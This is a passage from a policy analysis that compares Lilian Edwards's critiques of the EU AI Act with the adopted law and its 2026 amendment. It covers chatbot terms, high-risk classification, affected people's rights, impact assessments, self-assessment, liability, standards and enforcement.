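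They also pointed to China, where a generative AI service needs the regulator's approval before it can open to the public. Providers submit documents that include their terms, and by April 2024 the regulator had registered 117 models. Edwards and colleagues suggested that a regulator could use such a review to standardise terms and remove abusive ones. They offered no evidence that China's regulator has done this, and their sample could not test the idea because they collected Ernie Bot's terms before the Chinese rules took effect in August 2023. Advance approval would also give the state considerable influence over what people may generate.

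Cifrodelli and Edwards considered using the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which had not yet been drafted in July 2024. They had little hope for it because AI companies seemed to have "co-opted" the process. The finished code covers no duties concerning the fairness of terms for users.

Consumer law is the most promising of these remedies for the liability clauses. Many countries already make unfair terms in consumer contracts void, and these rules apply whether a chatbot is a host, a platform or a search engine. Edwards and colleagues thought some of the clauses they found might well be invalid under such laws. But someone has to challenge the clauses, and few individuals can afford to sue a large AI company over its terms. Consumer law also does not usually protect the small businesses that Article 28a was meant to help.

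## What became of Edwards's objections on risk lists, rights, self-assessment and enforcement?

Edwards's remaining objections in 2022 were that the draft listed high-risk uses without giving reasons, gave affected people no rights, and did not require a general assessment of AI systems' effects on fundamental rights. She also distrusted providers' self-assessments, the bodies that write standards, and the national authorities that would enforce the law. No point-by-point verdict by Edwards on the adopted text has been found, so the comparisons in this section between her objections and the final articles are not hers.

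### The lists of high-risk uses

The final Act still identifies high-risk uses by listing them in Annex III. Edwards had asked why the Council's 2021 draft added insurance to the list but not emotion recognition. The adopted Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the European Commission counts emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. Lawmakers filled the gap she pointed to by adding an entry, without adopting criteria for the whole list.

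Lawmakers changed the Act's scope again in July 2026, through the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment's official text, explains at length why "nudification" apps deserve a ban. It also explains that machinery largely leaves the Act's direct scope because lawmakers wanted simpler rules for that sector. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Edwards found much less justification in the drafts she read. However, the reasons given for individual changes do not explain why the older entries are on the Act's risk lists.

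The final Act also lets providers take their own systems off the high-risk list. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that puts CVs into a standard layout could therefore be exempt, but software that scores applicants on their personal data could not.

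Edwards wanted providers to classify their systems by published criteria, whereas the Commission defended fixed lists because they spared providers that judgement. Article 6 now requires providers to make that judgement if they want a listed system exempted from the high-risk category, but it does not require the outside certification that Edwards preferred. Providers can use the criteria to argue that a listed system is harmless, but a person harmed by an unlisted system cannot use them to argue that it should have counted as high-risk.

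The provider must document its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies advised against the change because it would weaken accountability and public trust. Lawmakers kept the duty but removed the requirement to register a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, so the public can see which condition a company relies on but not its argument for relying on it.

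### Complaints, explanations and collective action

Affected people gained several rights during the negotiations. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains. Complainants need not be personally affected, and organisations can complain too. The right extends beyond high-risk systems, as Edwards had wanted, although complaints about low-risk systems will seldom succeed because the Act places few duties on their providers.

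The authority must take complaints into account but does not have to answer them. Friedl and Gil Gasiola (2024) pointed out in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that lawmakers had deleted a duty to respond. Under the 2026 amendment, however, the Commission's AI Office must reply within four months if a national authority asks it to examine a system that the Office supervises, and it must give reasons if it decides not to act.

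Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for people who consider that a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make the decision, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right does not cover critical infrastructure and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start to apply.

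The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) says it successfully called for a right to an explanation, which Edwards's 2022 proposals did not include. An explanation would help the rejected job applicant in Edwards's account find out whether there is anything to complain about, but it would not reverse the decision.

Article 110 meets another of her demands by adding the AI Act to the EU laws that consumer groups can enforce through representative actions, in which one organisation sues on behalf of many people. The article has applied since 27 July 2026. The directive behind these actions protects consumers against traders, so it is more useful to someone refused credit by a bank than to someone refused welfare by a government department.

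The Act did not create the ombudsman Edwards had asked for. Its section on remedies, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 4*, covers complaints, explanations and whistleblower protection. If applicants in Portugal and Poland complain about the same hiring system, the two countries' authorities can cooperate, but no independent EU body is responsible for grouping such complaints and pressing for action. Edwards had also asked for affected people to have a say when a provider certifies its system, but the Act does not give them one.

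### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Edwards's most ambitious proposal, an impact assessment before release, survives in a much smaller form. Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. A welfare office must therefore carry out the assessment, but a private employer that buys hiring software usually does not have to, even though a biased hiring system can do comparable harm.

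The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and describe its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise. The mention of groups partly answers Edwards's complaint that the draft concentrated on individuals. But the deployer does not have to consider environmental effects, or ask whether the system works and whether anyone needs it.

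Friedl and Gil Gasiola objected that deployers have to plan what they will do if a risk materialises, but not how to prevent it. A public body could identify a risk of discrimination, write down how it would handle complaints and start using the system, as long as it broke no other law. Parliament had wanted deployers to involve representatives of affected people, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies, but according to the Verfassungsblog article, the final text also dropped this. Deployers must send the results of their assessment to the market surveillance authority, and public bodies must also enter a summary in the EU database, but Article 27 does not require anyone to publish the full assessment.

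Giving the assessment to deployers makes some sense on Edwards's own reasoning, because she had argued that much of the harm depends on how an organisation uses a system. But by then the developer has finished the product, so the assessment cannot give the early warning she hoped would lead developers to redesign a system before launch. Lawmakers did address her worry about duplication. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer can reuse the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

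### Self-assessment

In her November 2023 interview with the Infosys Knowledge Institute, Edwards said the high-risk rules had amazed her when she first read them, until she discovered that they were "a self-regulatory regime". She said that virtually all providers "will be marking their own homework", and that for the most part nobody would check it until someone got hurt. She compared this with privacy seals, the badges that vouch for a website's handling of personal data, and said their history showed that self-regulation does not work. Her 2022 paper had cited a related failure, the Safe Harbor scheme, under which US companies largely certified their own protection of Europeans' data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the scheme in 2015.

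The comparison is fair about incentives, since a company has little reason to fail its own product. It is less fair about the law, because privacy seals were mostly voluntary, whereas a provider under the AI Act must meet binding requirements, keep evidence that it has done so and pay a fine if it has not. The Act does leave the check before sale to the company.

The European Commission's *Article 43* leaves this check to providers for seven of the eight headings in Annex III, including employment, education, welfare and policing. These providers must use "internal control", which means reviewing their own quality management and technical documentation without an outside body. A provider of biometric systems can choose between internal control and an outside assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If it has not, or if the standards do not exist, an outside body must take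 part. Once the missing standards arrive, they may therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. This partly answers Edwards's point that AI changes after sale, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require a new assessment, even if the system keeps learning. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven headings without a new law, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

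Edwards herself set out the case for self-assessment in 2022: outside certification might cost too much, hold back innovation and encourage companies to move to countries with looser rules. She noted that existing practice ranges from extensive advance testing of medicines in the United States to largely private assessments under the GDPR. The Act still applies to providers who move abroad if they sell in the EU, but she acknowledged that some might leave the European market.

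The strongest practical argument for self-assessment at present is that the EU has been slow to set up the bodies that assess AI systems, so requiring providers to use them for every hiring or credit system could have created a long queue. But this supports introducing outside checks gradually rather than doing without them. Edwards had been willing to accept regular audits after release as a substitute if they were equally effective. The final Act requires providers to monitor their own systems after sale, but it does not require regular independent audits of high-risk systems.

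Legal scholars Smuha and Yeung similarly argue in *The European Union’s AI Act* that the adopted law delegates critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress.

### Can liability make up for weak checks?

Edwards expected most large companies to make a good-faith effort to comply, partly because, as she said in the interview, a failure to "mark your own homework properly" could count against them in court if an AI system caused harm. She called this arrangement "very clever". She had suggested a similar link between liability and diligence in 2022.

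At the time of the interview, the EU was considering two proposals that would have supported this argument. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by someone's fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached certain duties under the AI Act, a court could have presumed, under set conditions, that the breach led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

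The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court must presume a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The claimant does not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. But claimants can get compensation under the directive only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for discrimination or purely financial loss.

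The law now treats Edwards's two examples from the interview differently. In one, an autonomous vehicle runs people over. They could claim for their injuries under the directive, and a breach of safety rules could help them prove a defect. In the other, a system stops a fifth of Black applicants from getting into Harvard. Applicants to a European university could not claim for this under the directive. They would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national fault rules, without the presumption that the withdrawn proposal would have offered. The incentive Edwards described is therefore weakest for systems used in hiring, education and welfare, where providers also assess themselves.

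### Harmonised standards and the postponement

Standards determine what self-assessment means in practice, because the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies. Committees at the European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption begins once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

This gives the committees considerable power. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but somebody has to decide how to measure accuracy and how many errors are acceptable for different groups of people. Because these decisions are political as well as technical, Edwards objected to leaving them to bodies dominated by industry. Article 40 of the final Act calls for balanced representation and effective participation by all relevant stakeholders, but it does not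 give affected people a vote, and the Act does not fund the civil society groups that might represent them.

The standards were late, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that work on both standards and guidance was progressing slowly. The European Union gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply. They will now apply from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are unfinished.

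The postponement also affects systems launched before the high-risk rules apply, because the rules cover them only if their design later changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, the exemption extends to others with the same design, so a company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could sell it indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many AI systems will probably change enough to lose the exemption sooner, but companies still benefit from launching early and leaving the design unchanged.

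In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and argued that the Commission should never have proposed it. The criticism is justified for the high-risk rules, since people will wait at least 16 months longer for protection against harmful hiring or welfare systems. It is less convincing as a description of the whole amendment, which also added a ban and gave downstream companies better access to technical information.

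During the final negotiations in January 2024, Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), where Edwards had worked on secondment, urged governments and Parliament to approve the Act. He called it "not perfect" but a workable compromise if properly implemented, and argued that blocking or delaying it would empower the biggest AI companies to keep deploying AI without safeguards. The requirements the EU has since postponed include the data and oversight rules that he expected to protect workers and benefit claimants.

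### National authorities and the AI Office

Edwards was concerned that the national authorities enforcing the Act might lack money and expertise or come under industry's influence, especially in smaller countries. She was also concerned that market surveillance authorities were less active than data protection authorities, which were themselves struggling. She feared that national authorities would become bottlenecks, as some had under the GDPR.

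National governments have been slow to set up these authorities. The European Parliament's research service reported delays in March 2026, and the July amendment cited them as another reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The delays support Edwards's concern about capacity, but they do not show how the authorities will behave once they are working. The authorities cannot enforce the main high-risk requirements until December 2027.

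The amendment moves some enforcement to the AI Office. The office now has sole responsibility for AI systems in very large platforms and search engines, and for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, fine companies and impose daily penalties until they cooperate. It can also act on complaints from the public.

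If OpenAI sold a hiring system built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it as the provider, but a national authority would supervise a small company that built a hiring system on OpenAI's model. National authorities would also supervise the employers who use either system. The new arrangement makes it harder for the largest AI companies to benefit from a weak national regulator, but it could turn the AI Office into a bottleneck. The European Parliament and Council require "adequate resources" for the office, but they don't specify an amount, and the funding is subject to the normal budget process.

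Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, also depend on the market surveillance authorities. Under the amended Article 77, rights bodies request documents about an AI system from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary and reply without undue delay. They can still approach companies directly if another law gives them that power. Otherwise, an equality authority investigating a hiring system will need the market surveillance authority's cooperation to see the provider's records.
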